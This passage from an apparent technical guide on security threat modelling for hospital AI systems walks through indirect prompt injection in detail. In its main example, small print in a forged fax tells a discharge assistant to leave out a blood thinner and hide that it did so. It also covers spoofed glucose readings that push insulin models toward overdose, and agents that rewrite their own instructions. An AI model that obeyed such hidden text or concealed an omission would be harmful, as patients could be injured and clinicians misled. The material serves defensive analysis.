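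A hospital that buys the discharge assistant should start from the chat assistant's diagram, and one that trains its own sepsis score should start from the monitoring system's. Neither diagram covers the whole subject. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave poisoned training data to contracts with the supplier. They also assume the language model's outputs are trustworthy, and they exclude overreliance, the risk that people believe a wrong answer. A hospital can't make that assumption, because the attack on the discharge assistant reaches the patient only if a clinician believes the draft.

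Length is also a problem, because asking every applicable STRIDE question about every element would mean 167 questions for the chat assistant and 147 for the monitoring system, even before using ATLAS. Neither study ranks the threats it found. Jaal and Bahsi asked four experts to review their results, and all four agreed that the threats were relevant, but one wanted to see the impact of each. Without that information, the list doesn't distinguish a threat that could kill a patient from one that would inconvenience the billing office. Teams can use attack trees and numerical scores to rank the threats.

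### From a fax to a proposed order

The table below gives part of a threat model for the invented discharge assistant. A complete one would have several times as many rows.

| Element | Threat | Hospital scenario | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fax sender | Spoofing | A forged letter from a real clinic reports that a doctor has stopped a medicine | Staff phone the clinic before acting on a change |
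| Flow from fax server to connector | Tampering (indirect prompt injection) | Small print tells the language model to leave out a blood thinner | Software compares the draft with the medicines in the EHR |
| Connector's chart-reading account | Information disclosure | Hidden text makes the assistant open another patient's chart | The EHR limits the account to the patient going home |
| Connector's order-writing account | Elevation of privilege | A thief uses the account's key to file a final order | The EHR itself rejects orders without a signature |
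| Vendor's log | Repudiation | Nobody can show which fax led to a harmful order | The hospital keeps its own copy of each fax and draft |
| Language model | Denial of service | Hundreds of junk faxes delay every discharge on a Friday afternoon | The fax server limits volume, and staff can write summaries by hand |

The second row is the attack that has come up since the assistant first appeared. The attacker needs a fax number and a convincing letterhead, both of which may be on a clinic's website. The letter instructs software preparing a medication list to omit apixaban, a common blood thinner, and not to mention the omission. A fax reproduces only dark marks, so white text on a white page would fail. The attacker instead puts the instruction in small print at the foot of the letter, where it looks like a confidentiality notice.

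The fax server stores the page as a picture, and text recognition software turns it into plain text. This helps the attacker because the small print loses its size and position and becomes one more sentence in the letter. The connector then sends the letter and the patient's chart to the vendor's cloud in a single request, and the language model there cannot reliably separate the vendor's instructions from the attacker's.

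If the attack works, the draft comes back without apixaban. The connector files it in the EHR under its own service account, so the proposed orders look like the assistant's usual work and nothing on the screen indicates that the fax influenced them. The clinician sees eleven correct medicines and has to notice that a twelfth is missing. If the clinician misses this and signs, the patient goes home without apixaban's protection against stroke.

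More simply, an attacker could leave out the instruction and write that a cardiologist had stopped the apixaban last week. This is a forged fact rather than prompt injection, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it. The language model would be working correctly if it included the change. The threat model therefore needs both the first and second rows, with a different control for each.

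The altered summary also stays in the chart, and at the patient's next admission the assistant will read it as part of the hospital's own record. The usual way of drawing boundaries can cause a team to miss this risk. Both 2025 studies generally treat elements inside the same boundary as trusted and don't analyse the flows between them. Nagaraja and Bahsi, for example, put the healthcare platform and the patient database inside one boundary and assume mutual trust between them. A hospital team that drew one boundary around its EHR and connector would examine the fax line but skip the flow of chart data, even though the chart contains old faxes, letters from other clinics and messages from patients.

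Drawing boundaries by who wrote the text, as well as by which computer holds it, would be safer. A note by a hospital doctor and a scanned letter from an unknown sender can sit in the same database but deserve different treatment. The team should also record every flow it decides to trust, so that somebody can check the decision later. In the monitoring study, two of the four experts mentioned the risk from insiders, who start on the trusted side.

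### Starting from the harm

A team can also work backwards from an injury to the patient and ask how an attacker could cause it. A group at the University of British Columbia has developed this approach with blood glucose management systems. In these systems, a sensor sends a patient's readings to a phone app, which predicts blood glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead and recommends an insulin dose. Some pass the dose directly to a pump.

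In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues showed how false glucose readings could lead to an insulin overdose. The commercial app they had in mind uses a secret algorithm, so they attacked a published prediction model instead. They used OhioT1DM, a public dataset of glucose readings taken about every five minutes for eight weeks from six people with type 1 diabetes.

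They assumed the attacker could use known weaknesses to intercept the sensor's Bluetooth signal and change the glucose readings. The attacker could also read, but not alter, the patient's meals and insulin doses on the phone. A software tool then searched for false readings that would push the prediction into the high range. The researchers kept these below 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset, so that they would look physically possible.

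The attack made the prediction model treat normal or low glucose as high, though success rates varied from 28% to 100% depending on the patient and whether they had recently eaten. An app that relied on such a prediction would recommend insulin to somebody who did not need it, and the dose could be fatal if their glucose was already low. The experiment used recorded data, so it did not measure how often a patient or a pump's safety limits would stop the dose. It does show that false readings can mislead this kind of model.

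Elnawawy and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for such systems because it groups every way of altering the readings under "tampering" and doesn't account for attacks through connected devices. The second complaint seems too strong. A team that includes the sensor in its diagram will ask about tampering on the Bluetooth link, and Jaal and Bahsi's diagram includes home sensors. The real weakness is that "tampering" covers both a harmless error of 3 mg/dL and a change that causes an overdose. Elnawawy and colleagues also point out that permission to read an insulin pump's commands looks like a minor weakness when the pump is considered alone, but helps an attacker choose more effective false readings. An analyst who rates each element separately could easily miss this connection.

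In a later paper, the group and colleagues at the University of Virginia and elsewhere used a method called STPA-Sec, a security version of an accident analysis technique. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, applied it to d-Nav, an insulin dosing system, in roughly these steps:

1. Choose a harm, in this case dangerously low blood glucose.
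2. Identify an unsafe control action that would cause it, which was "injecting excess insulin".
3. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives each command and which information the command depends on.
4. List the technology in each part and search public databases for its known weaknesses.
5. Work out how an attacker could use a weakness to bring about the unsafe action.

For the last step, Mitra and colleagues gave a language model the system description and a known flaw in a home Wi-Fi router. It produced a nine-step attack that begins with finding the patient's network and ends with the wrong dose. The attack is plausible but untested, and two of its steps are in the wrong order. Step five alters the glucose reading, but the attacker doesn't calculate the false value until step six. Mitra and colleagues note that their tool ignores existing safeguards, so analysts must remove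 any attacks that the device already prevents. Analysts should also check the order of the steps.

The same paper draws on accident reports. It identifies more than 1,460 adverse events involving devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024. About 61% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. These were accidents, but an attacker may be able to cause the same problems deliberately, so a hospital's own incident reports are a good place to look for unsafe actions.

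For the discharge assistant, the team could begin with the order for a blood thinner. Analysts who use this method usually ask whether harm could follow if somebody fails to give a command, gives it wrongly or at the wrong time, or lets it last too long or not long enough. A missing order could lead to a stroke, an unnecessary one could cause a fatal bleed in a patient who has just had surgery, and a seven-day supply could run out before the follow-up appointment. The team then works backwards from each case to ask what the clinician would have to see, or fail to see, to sign. This leads the team to the problem that omissions are hard to spot, which none of the 57 STRIDE questions covers.

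These questions are another reason to include a clinician. A security engineer may not know that seven days is too short, or that the ward pharmacist, who checks every discharge on weekdays, is away on Sundays. Clinicians can also suggest attackers engineers might overlook. Chang and colleagues describe patients who might falsify data to move up a surgical waiting list or hide a stigmatised condition, and staff who might manipulate results to bill for unnecessary treatment. A patient who wants more opioids could hand over a doctored letter for the assistant to read.

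Starting from harm takes longer per threat, however, and a team that thinks only about doses will miss the theft of 15,000 charts from the vendor's log. A sensible compromise is to apply STRIDE to the whole diagram and analyse the three or four most dangerous control actions in depth.

### The health sector council's template

The Health Sector Coordinating Council provides a threat model template short enough for a hospital with no specialist staff to use. The first part identifies the system, its risk tier and the data it processes. The second summarises the inputs, the type of AI, the outputs and any outside services. The third is a table of eight threats, each with a healthcare scenario, and the hospital fills in the likelihood, impact, overall risk, controls and residual risk (the risk left after controls) for each.

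The table also has a column for ATLAS references, which is filled in for five threats: training data poisoning, evasion, model inversion, model extraction and supply chain compromise. It is blank for direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and excessive agency.

Hospitals can fill in two of these blanks. ATLAS lists prompt injection as AML.T0051, a code that also appears in MITRE D3FEND, a related catalogue of defences. D3FEND's *Direct* gives AML.T0051.000 for the direct form, and its *Indirect* gives AML.T0051.001 for the indirect form. The forged fax should be listed under AML.T0051.001. The council could have included a reference, since Nagaraja and Bahsi had already matched prompt injection to an ATLAS entry in 2024.

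The template has no row for AML.T0051.002, a variant that also matters here. MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered* describes it as an attack in which a user's action or another event sets off malicious text that may already be in the victim's systems. A fax could sit in a patient's chart for weeks and take effect only when a clinician starts the discharge. Leaving excessive agency blank is easier to justify because Nagaraja and Bahsi found no direct equivalent, but MITRE has since added techniques for agents, so a hospital should search the current version first.

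Missing codes are a minor fault, because a hospital can describe an attack without one. The template's more serious faults are that it has no space for a data flow diagram or trust boundaries, and that its eight threats do not include a stolen service account key. A team that only filled in the rows could finish without noticing that the discharge assistant has an account that can write orders. The council's separate list of threats to agents would help, because it includes an agent that opens unrelated patients' records and one that uses another agent to gain access it lacks. Hospitals should attach a diagram to the template, add rows for conventional attacks on each service account, and have a clinician write the scenarios.

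## Ranking attack paths with trees and scores

The threat list for the invented discharge assistant does not show which threat to address first, partly because the threats depend on one another. For example, if the EHR rejected unsigned orders, a stolen key to the order-writing account would be far less useful to an attacker. To set priorities, the team needs to know how threats combine into a complete attack and how hard each combination is to carry out.

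### Building an attack-defence tree

An attack-defence tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps that lead to it underneath, and defences attached to the steps they make harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 threat model covered a hospital chat assistant. In two papers from March 2026, they turned the threats from that model into trees, which they scored differently in each paper.

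Both papers start from the same three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking EHR data and disrupting access to it. The steps below each goal are either preconditions or execution steps. Preconditions are things that must already have gone wrong, such as an attacker getting a clinician's password. The execution step is the attack that then becomes possible.

Three connectors join the steps:

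- **OR** means that any one branch is enough. An attacker can steal a password or infect a clinician's computer.
- **AND** means that every branch is necessary. To poison a model, an attacker needs access to the training data, a scheduled retraining and weak checks on the data.
- **Ordered AND** means that the steps must happen in sequence. Nagaraja and Bahsi join preconditions to execution this way, because an attacker needs a way in before the attack can begin.

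A small tree for the discharge assistant could have these parts:

| Part of the tree | What happens | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A patient goes home without a blood thinner | |
| Precondition A | A clerk files a forged fax in the patient's chart | The clerk phones the clinic first |
| Precondition B (OR) | Someone sends a message from the patient's online account, and it enters the chart | The website asks for a second proof of identity |
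| Execution (ordered AND) | Hidden text makes the model leave out the medicine, and the clinician signs | Software compares the draft with the medicines in the EHR |

Even without numbers, the tree shows that phoning the clinic does nothing about the online account, while the comparison software covers both routes.

A hospital should check a published tree's preconditions before copying it. For prompt injection, Nagaraja and Bahsi list a hijacked account, a hijacked computer, a malicious authorised user, a stolen key and intercepted web traffic, but none of these covers the forged fax.

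### Multiplying likelihood by impact

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses the simpler scoring method. It multiplies a likelihood rating from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) by an impact rating from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or system-wide failure). The paper gives results for the first goal, interfering with medical procedures.

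| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihoods are the two researchers' own judgements. They considered the technical skill and clinical knowledge each attack requires, and rated each risk by its easiest path. Misdiagnosis got a 4 because prompt injection can cause it with only ordinary access and no medical knowledge. Unauthorised procedures got a 3 because they usually require both a misleading instruction and a failure by the orchestrator, which plans the chat assistant's steps, to check the instruction before carrying it out.

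Each rating has a written reason, so a clinician or engineer can dispute it. But Nagaraja and Bahsi left review by healthcare and security experts to future work, and some ratings look doubtful. Their scale assigns a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need insider access, yet they raise the likelihood of tampering with a user's session from 3 to 4 if the attacker is an insider. The scale seems to mix up how many people could attempt an attack with how easily they would succeed.

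The discharge assistant's missing blood thinner belongs under corrupted medication recommendations, which scored 16. But the omission could cause a fatal stroke, so by the paper's definition the impact should be 5 rather than 4, which raises the score to 20, the same as misdiagnosis. A one-point disagreement about impact therefore changes the ranking. Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5), though few hospitals would treat them alike.

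### Scoring a path with CVSS

The second method replaces the likelihood rating with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1, which is the work of FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams. They give every step in the tree an exploitability score, E, which is higher for easier attacks:

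E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The number 8.22 is a fixed scaling factor. The analyst chooses a value for each of the other four terms, and the standard supplies the weight for that value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV (attack vector) | How close the attacker must get | Any network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
| AC (attack complexity) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
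| PR (privileges required) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| UI (user interaction) | Whether somebody else must do something | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

Each parent node's score then comes from the branches below it. An OR node takes the highest score among its branches, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. An AND or ordered AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest necessary step limits the whole attack.

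Impact enters only once, at the goal, so that a long path doesn't count the same harm several times. It depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each of which is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The final score is the impact plus the path's exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high.

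In the discharge assistant's tree, anyone can send the forged fax remotely without special access, but a clerk must file it. Its exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.8. The online message needs a patient's login but no help from staff, which swaps the last two weights, so it also scores 2.8. The execution step scores the same because it needs no further access but requires the clinician's signature.

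The OR takes the higher of 2.8 and 2.8, and the ordered AND takes the lower of that result and the execution step's 2.8, so the path scores 2.8. An attack that only alters information has a high impact on integrity only, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6. The two unrounded scores add up to 6.43, which rounds up to a final score of 6.5, or medium.

### A defence on one route lowers the score for both

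Suppose clerks start phoning the clinic before they file a fax. The fax attack then works only if the clinic doesn't answer or a clerk skips the call, so its complexity rises from low to high and its exploitability falls to 1.6. The online message still scores 2.8, so an attacker who picks the easiest route would use it, and the path's score should stay at 6.5.

Under the paper's method, the score falls to 5.3 because Nagaraja and Bahsi add a rule that sets the complexity of the execution step by a majority vote among the preconditions, with a tie counting as high. After the change, one precondition has low complexity and the other high, so the execution step's complexity becomes high and its exploitability drops to 1.6. The ordered AND then takes the lower of 2.8 and 1.6. The hospital records an improvement, although the attacker with the patient's password faces the same task as before.

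The rule is based on the idea that an attacker who struggled to get in will usually have less freedom to act afterwards. That may be true of an attacker who used the defended route, but it doesn't apply to one who used the other. The rule therefore contradicts the OR, which assumes that attackers choose the easiest branch. The problem affects the paper's own teaching example as well as the discharge assistant, since hardening one of the example's two preconditions also lowers the score.

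Nagaraja and Bahsi call it "conservative" to count a tie as high complexity, but a cautious assessor would assume that the attack stays easy. The rule can even improve a hospital's score when attackers have more ways in. If the team added two difficult routes to the original tree and no defences, the vote would be tied at two each and the score would fall from 6.5 to 5.3.

Teams can avoid the problem by scoring each route from start to finish and then taking the highest result. With phone calls in place, the fax route has an exploitability of 1.6 and the message route 2.8, so the score stays at 6.5. If the hospital instead installed the comparison software and this raised the complexity of the execution step, both routes would fall to 1.6 and the score to 5.3. The software then ranks above the phone calls, which is consistent with the tree.

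### What different sets of defences achieve

Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four sets of defences on two paths to the first goal, prompt injection and orchestration errors (in which an attacker interferes with the orchestrator). They rated the cost of each control from 1 (a small change by one engineer) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme) and gave the range for each set.

| Defences | Prompt injection: score | Cost levels | Orchestration errors: score | Cost levels |
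|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Major preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions and the execution step | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

For prompt injection, the first set protects only users' computers, by tying each login session to a known device. This achieves little because stolen passwords and malicious staff remain threats. Hardening all five preconditions takes six controls, including stronger logins, tighter staff permissions and better encryption of web traffic. The execution-only set cleans up incoming text, separates it from instructions with markers and adds rules against attempts to override those instructions. It achieves more than half the reduction without changing the hospital's login systems.

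Adding human approval for high-impact actions to the six controls has a cost level of 4 and leaves the score at 5.3. The preconditions already limit the path's exploitability to 1.6, so making the execution step harder doesn't lower the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can help a hospital avoid paying twice for the same reduction. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for dangerous actions. That seems right, since the six controls could fail in practice and the formula doesn't account for the value of a backup.

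The majority rule does not change any of the scores in this comparison, because the defended preconditions or the execution controls would produce the same minimum without it. But the scores do depend on which preconditions are listed. None of the six controls would stop the forged fax, so if a hospital added it to the prompt injection path and scored each route separately, the path's score would return to 6.5.

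The cost levels are harder to use. The paper aims to find the greatest reduction per unit of cost, but its levels are ranks, so a hospital can't add them up or divide by them. For example, six controls together are rated "2–3", which looks cheaper than the "3" given to one of those six alone. A hospital would need its own estimates of staff time and money before choosing controls.

The benefits of the controls are also assumptions. Nagaraja and Bahsi model a text filter as a change from low to high attack complexity, which cuts a step's exploitability by 43% whether the filter stops half of all attacks or nearly all of them. Human approval cuts it by 27%, whether a pharmacist checks each medicine or a tired doctor signs everything. These percentages do not measure probability, because FIRST tuned the CVSS weights to match experts' ideas of severity. It also accepted scores up to half a point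 outside the intended band. The gap of 0.6 between the execution-only set and the six controls is therefore weak evidence that the six are worth the extra work.

### Borrowed scores and harm outside the assistant

A system still being designed has no known flaws to score. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore looked for a similar flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws, and used its values. If several flaws matched, they chose the easiest to exploit, and if none did, they adapted one by analogy. They argue that estimates not based on such a large body of data would be vague.

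Borrowed scores are traceable, because a reader can look up each flaw and object to the comparison. But a weakness in another organisation's web software is weak evidence of how easily a fax gets past a particular hospital's clerks. The official scores are also less reliable than they appear, since *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?* (2025) reports inconsistencies in the scores given to CVE entries.

The method also leaves out effects beyond the assistant. In CVSS, an analyst marks the scope as "changed" when a flaw in one system harms another that has its own access controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi always leave scope unchanged to keep their scores comparable, and they exclude attacks that spread to outside systems. This suits a diagram that puts the assistant and the records inside the same trust boundary, but an attack on the discharge assistant causes harm across a trust boundary, in the hospital's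 EHR. Under the changed-scope formula in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the score for that attack rises from 6.5 (medium) to 7.4 (high).

CVSS also reflects harm to patients poorly. An integrity impact of 0.56 could stand for a missing blood thinner or a wrong appointment time. FIRST lists threats to life among the factors that CVSS does not cover, and expects organisations to consider them separately. When version 3.1 came out, SecurityWeek reported that healthcare security specialists had long complained of misleading scores.

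The standard's optional environmental metrics already provide part of the remedy. They let an organisation give integrity 1.5 times its usual weight if losing it would probably be catastrophic for the people it serves. The discharge assistant's score then rises from 6.5 to 8.3, even with scope unchanged. The score still rates a computer system, so a clinician should write the expected injury beside it.

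Neither of the March 2026 papers tested its scores against real attacks. A hospital therefore can't know whether a path that scores 7.5 succeeds more often than one that scores 5.9, or whether the recommended controls reduce successful attacks by roughly the amount shown.

### Why so many attacks get the same score

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) examined whether CVSS can distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated every attack with CVSS and three other scoring systems. The researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them. They found that scores varied little between attacks, especially in systems such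 as CVSS that offer a few fixed values for each factor.

Some of that sameness may come from the scoring method, because averaging three ratings and rounding the result tends to remove differences. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their approach on nine known software flaws, and the AI ratings matched the official CVSS values exactly for seven. But the flaws were years old, so the models may have seen the official scores during training. In a larger test, six language models rated more than 31,000 CVE entries from short descriptions and showed consistent weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs can assist with vulnerability scoring, but context still matters* (2025).

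Nagaraja and Bahsi accept the finding for single attacks but argue that CVSS scores can distinguish attacks once a tree joins them into paths. Their results don't support this very well, because 13 of the 15 undefended branches they scored across the three goals scored 7.5. The branches include poisoned models, stolen sessions and overloaded servers, which need quite different repairs.

They reply that the clustering results from deliberate choices. Attackers on a network can use most of the paths without special access, and each goal has one high impact and no others. They add that the tree still shows where the weaknesses are, and that the change in score after a defence matters more than the starting score. They also suggest moving to CVSS 4.0, which has more detailed metrics.

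The point about the tree is good, since an engineer learns more from seeing that two attacks share a weak login than from the number 7.5. The point about changes in score is less persuasive, because five of the eight sets of defences ended at the same score, 5.3. Such ties are hard to avoid because, for an attack over a network, the formula's remaining three terms allow only ten values of E, and realistic attacks use just a few of them.

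### Using measured success rates

Published experiments offer another source of numbers. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present an automated method that ranks attacks on machine learning systems partly by how often similar attacks have worked. It has four main steps:

1. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker and the damage that different failures would cause.
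2. Software calculates how feasible each attack is, using answers such as whether this attacker can alter the training data.
3. It searches a database of research papers for attacks on similar systems and estimates a success rate, giving closer matches more weight.
4. It combines feasibility, success rate and impact into a score from 0 to 10.

A separate questionnaire for each attacker would suit a hospital, because a stranger with a fax machine and an employee in the radiology department have very different opportunities to attack. The success rates also add evidence that is missing from both tree methods.

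Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems, including an email malware filter and a tool that ranks product reviews. None of the six was clinical. Three specialists rated FRAME's accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, but they saw its ranking before judging it and may have agreed more readily than if they had first made their own. The database also contains errors. A language model extracted the results from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

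The printed equation for impact makes the total smaller as the damage gets worse, which contradicts the explanation beside it and is probably a misprint. The formula for rescoring an attack after a defence also has a problem. If retraining a model cuts an attack's success rate to 30%, FRAME multiplies the old score by 0.3, so 6.0 becomes 1.8. But the old score already includes the original success rate. If that rate was 50%, replacing it with 30% would give 3.6, twice FRAME's result.

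FRAME would probably work better for a hospital's image reader than for the discharge assistant, because 56% of the publications in its database concern computer vision. It also scores each model separately, so it would not trace a forged letter from the fax server to a signed order. An attack tree traces that route well, but it rates how often the hidden instruction works only as high or low. A hospital could combine the two by drawing the tree, scoring each route from start to finish, and replacing the complexity guess for the execution step with the success rate from its own tests. Until the hospital has run those tests, the tree is a better guide than the scores to where a control would block the most routes.

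## Security architecture review: placing the controls

Once an attack tree has shown where a control is most needed, architecture reviewers check whether the design has one there and whether it would still work if an attacker took over the component in front of it. They should assume that an attacker can sometimes make a language model write anything, and then check what the rest of the system would do with that text.

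### What reviewers receive and what they decide

For the hypothetical discharge assistant, reviewers would start with the data flow diagram, the threat model, a list of every account and its permissions, and a record of the data sent to the vendor. They should compare the account list with the live settings, because the EHR may allow more than the "drafts only" access listed in a document.

For each threat, reviewers ask which component stops it, who can bypass that component, and what would happen to a patient if the component failed. They then record the changes the project team must make, the conditions for launch (such as a successful test of the off switch), and any unresolved risks.

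Telling the model in its prompt to ignore commands in faxes is a weak answer to the first question. In *Caging the Agents*, Maiti (2026) describes four layers of protection for nine AI agents at a health technology company where he is an executive. He calls the layer that labels outside text as untrusted the most brittle, because it relies on the model following instructions. The other three layers isolate the agent from the computer it runs on, store its keys elsewhere and restrict its network traffic, and text in a fax cannot switch them off.

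### Following the data to the model

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends separate environments for training, testing and live use. The test copy of the discharge assistant should use fictitious patient records and its own keys, so that an intruder on the test server finds no real charts and no way into the live EHR. Separation doesn't protect against data that an attacker corrupted before it reached the training environment. The council also recommends digital signatures on models, which show whether anyone has swapped the file since the vendor signed it, though a vendor could unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

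Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. The connector could sit in its own zone and reach only the fax server, the EHR and the vendor's address. Then an intruder on the fax server could not reach the infusion pumps, and hidden text could not make the connector send a chart to an unknown website.

The lists would not stop the forged fax, however, because it uses only permitted connections. Stolen data can also leave through these connections. Some of the agents Maiti describes are allowed to contact Slack or GitHub, and an attacker could have them post patient records there. The lists also need regular updates because cloud services change their addresses.

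Checks on incoming documents can reject the crudest attacks. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, redesigned an application that writes medical reports and attacked both versions. One new control compares incoming text with 55 known injection phrases and looks for suspicious keywords. It rejected 2 of the 20 attacks hidden in patient record fields, both blunt commands to override earlier instructions. Two of the attacks it missed looked like physicians' notes and told the model what probability of Covid-19 to report. Both worked on all five models in the study. The filter rejected no legitimate requests, so a hospital loses little by having one, but a forged letter in ordinary clinical language would probably pass.

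### Keeping instructions apart from data

Stronger designs limit what a model can do once it has read untrusted text. In plan-then-execute, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends, an agent commits to a list of steps before it reads any outside material, so text in a fax cannot add a step, but it can still change what a step produces. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that emails somebody's schedule to their boss, and text hidden in the calendar can alter that email. This weakness matters for the discharge assistant because the attacker wants a normal-looking draft with one medicine missing.

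In a dual-model design, one model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, shows that an injection then cannot add actions, but it can make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan will use. Private data can also leak if the quarantined model copies it into a reply that the plan sends out.

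Labels that follow each piece of data through the system can block many such leaks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a planner that uses labels this way. FIDES securely completed a wide range of tasks in a standard agent benchmark, with a "modest loss in utility".

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) restrict what the quarantined model can pass on. It may return numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text, which leaves nowhere to put an instruction. They built shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents this way, and the success rate of prompt injection fell to zero in all three. The agents could still do useful work, but with less information. The shopping agent, for example, received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10.

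In the discharge assistant, a quarantined model could read each fax and fill in a short form with the medicine (from the hospital's drug list), the change (started, stopped or new dose) and the date. The form has no field for an instruction to leave out apixaban and conceal the omission. The attacker could at most produce an entry listing apixaban as stopped, which the clinician would see beside the fax.

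That is an improvement, because information that would have been silently omitted is now replaced by a claim that can be seen. The claim may still be false, and Jacob and colleagues' design is not meant to stop attacks that use misleading facts. The form also leaves out the letter's reasoning, so a clinician would have to open the fax to learn that the patient had been bleeding.

Kearns measured a similar limit in a medical application. The application's new version divides the work among several agents, each with its own data and tools, and a fixed policy blocks any tool call that is not on an agent's list. The success rate of attacks with aims outside the report, such as exposing records or misusing tools, fell from 22% to 2.5%. The success rate of attacks that altered the diagnosis through record fields hardly changed, falling from 77% to 73%. These attacks needed no extra access, because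 the application already states a diagnosis as part of its normal function.

The redesign did not make the application less useful overall. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, although a typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer. Kearns scored every attack without a second reviewer, used five small models and started from a poorly protected application, so another hospital might see a smaller benefit.

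### Retrieval, output and logs

The connector, not the model, should choose which chart to open, and the EHR should refuse requests for any other patient. Injected text then cannot make the assistant fetch another patient's record. The application Kearns redesigned originally assembled its requests from copies of records on the user's side, where the database's access rules no longer applied. A logged-in user could alter a request on its way to the server, and moving the assembly to the server prevented this. Limits on retrieval do not help when the harmful text is already in the right patient's chart, for example in a fax from last month.

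Output validation is the last automatic check before a draft reaches the EHR. A fixed format keeps out unexpected commands, and a range check catches a tenfold dose. Neither detects a missing medicine, so software also has to compare the draft with the patient's current medication list.

Kearns suggests a stronger but untested arrangement where values from trusted tools go into the report after the model has finished, so injected text cannot overwrite them. For the discharge assistant, the EHR could supply the medication list, and the model could only propose changes to it. If the model left out apixaban, the drug would stay on the list until a clinician stopped it.

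Clinical judgements are harder to check. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, separate a patient's findings from judgements such as diagnoses and recommendations, then test each judgement against the findings alone. This cut attack success to 4–7% on MedQA, a set of exam-style medical questions, and kept accuracy on cases without an attack. The method would probably be less effective against a letter that invents a finding. If the forged fax reported a stomach bleed, for example, that finding would support the recommendation to stop the blood thinner.

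Logs should record the assistant's account, the clinician who authorised its work, the fax, the draft and the model version. Staff can then find every patient whose draft relied on a forged letter, although logging does not prevent attacks. A log can show that a doctor signed at 16:52, but not whether the doctor read the list.

### Accounts and keys

The council wants every non-human identity to follow the principle of least privilege, meaning each account gets only the access its task requires. An agent that looks up medicines should not hold a key that can change orders. The discharge assistant has separate accounts for reading and writing, but this achieves little if both keys are in the same file.

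The council also wants hospitals to replace keys on a schedule and, where possible, to issue them only when needed. A key for the discharge assistant could cover one patient and expire after ten minutes. A thief who found it in an old log could not use it, but an intruder who controlled the connector could keep requesting new keys.

Keys often end up in places nobody intended. Maiti reports that an audit found 12 in one agent's start-up file, and that two agents had credential files that any user of the same machine could read. His remedy is a small companion program that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the companion but cannot steal the keys. The company was still moving to this arrangement when he wrote, so he based his claim that the full design addresses nine of eleven known attack patterns on matching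 controls to attacks rather than on testing.

AI systems should not use a person's account. If an assistant logged in as a doctor, it could do everything the doctor can do, and no one could tell from the log which of them had acted. An AI system also should not be able to create credentials, widen its own access or edit its own instructions. Maiti's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that by default lets an agent rewrite its own instruction files. An attacker who manipulated such an agent once could permanently change its behaviour by having it rewrite those files.

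The same problem affects AI that guards other AI. In Maiti's account, another agent with remote access to all nine machines carried out the audit. This agent cannot alter its own activity log, but Maiti accepts that it is the most valuable target in the group. An ordinary scanning program that reads no outside text would be harder to manipulate.

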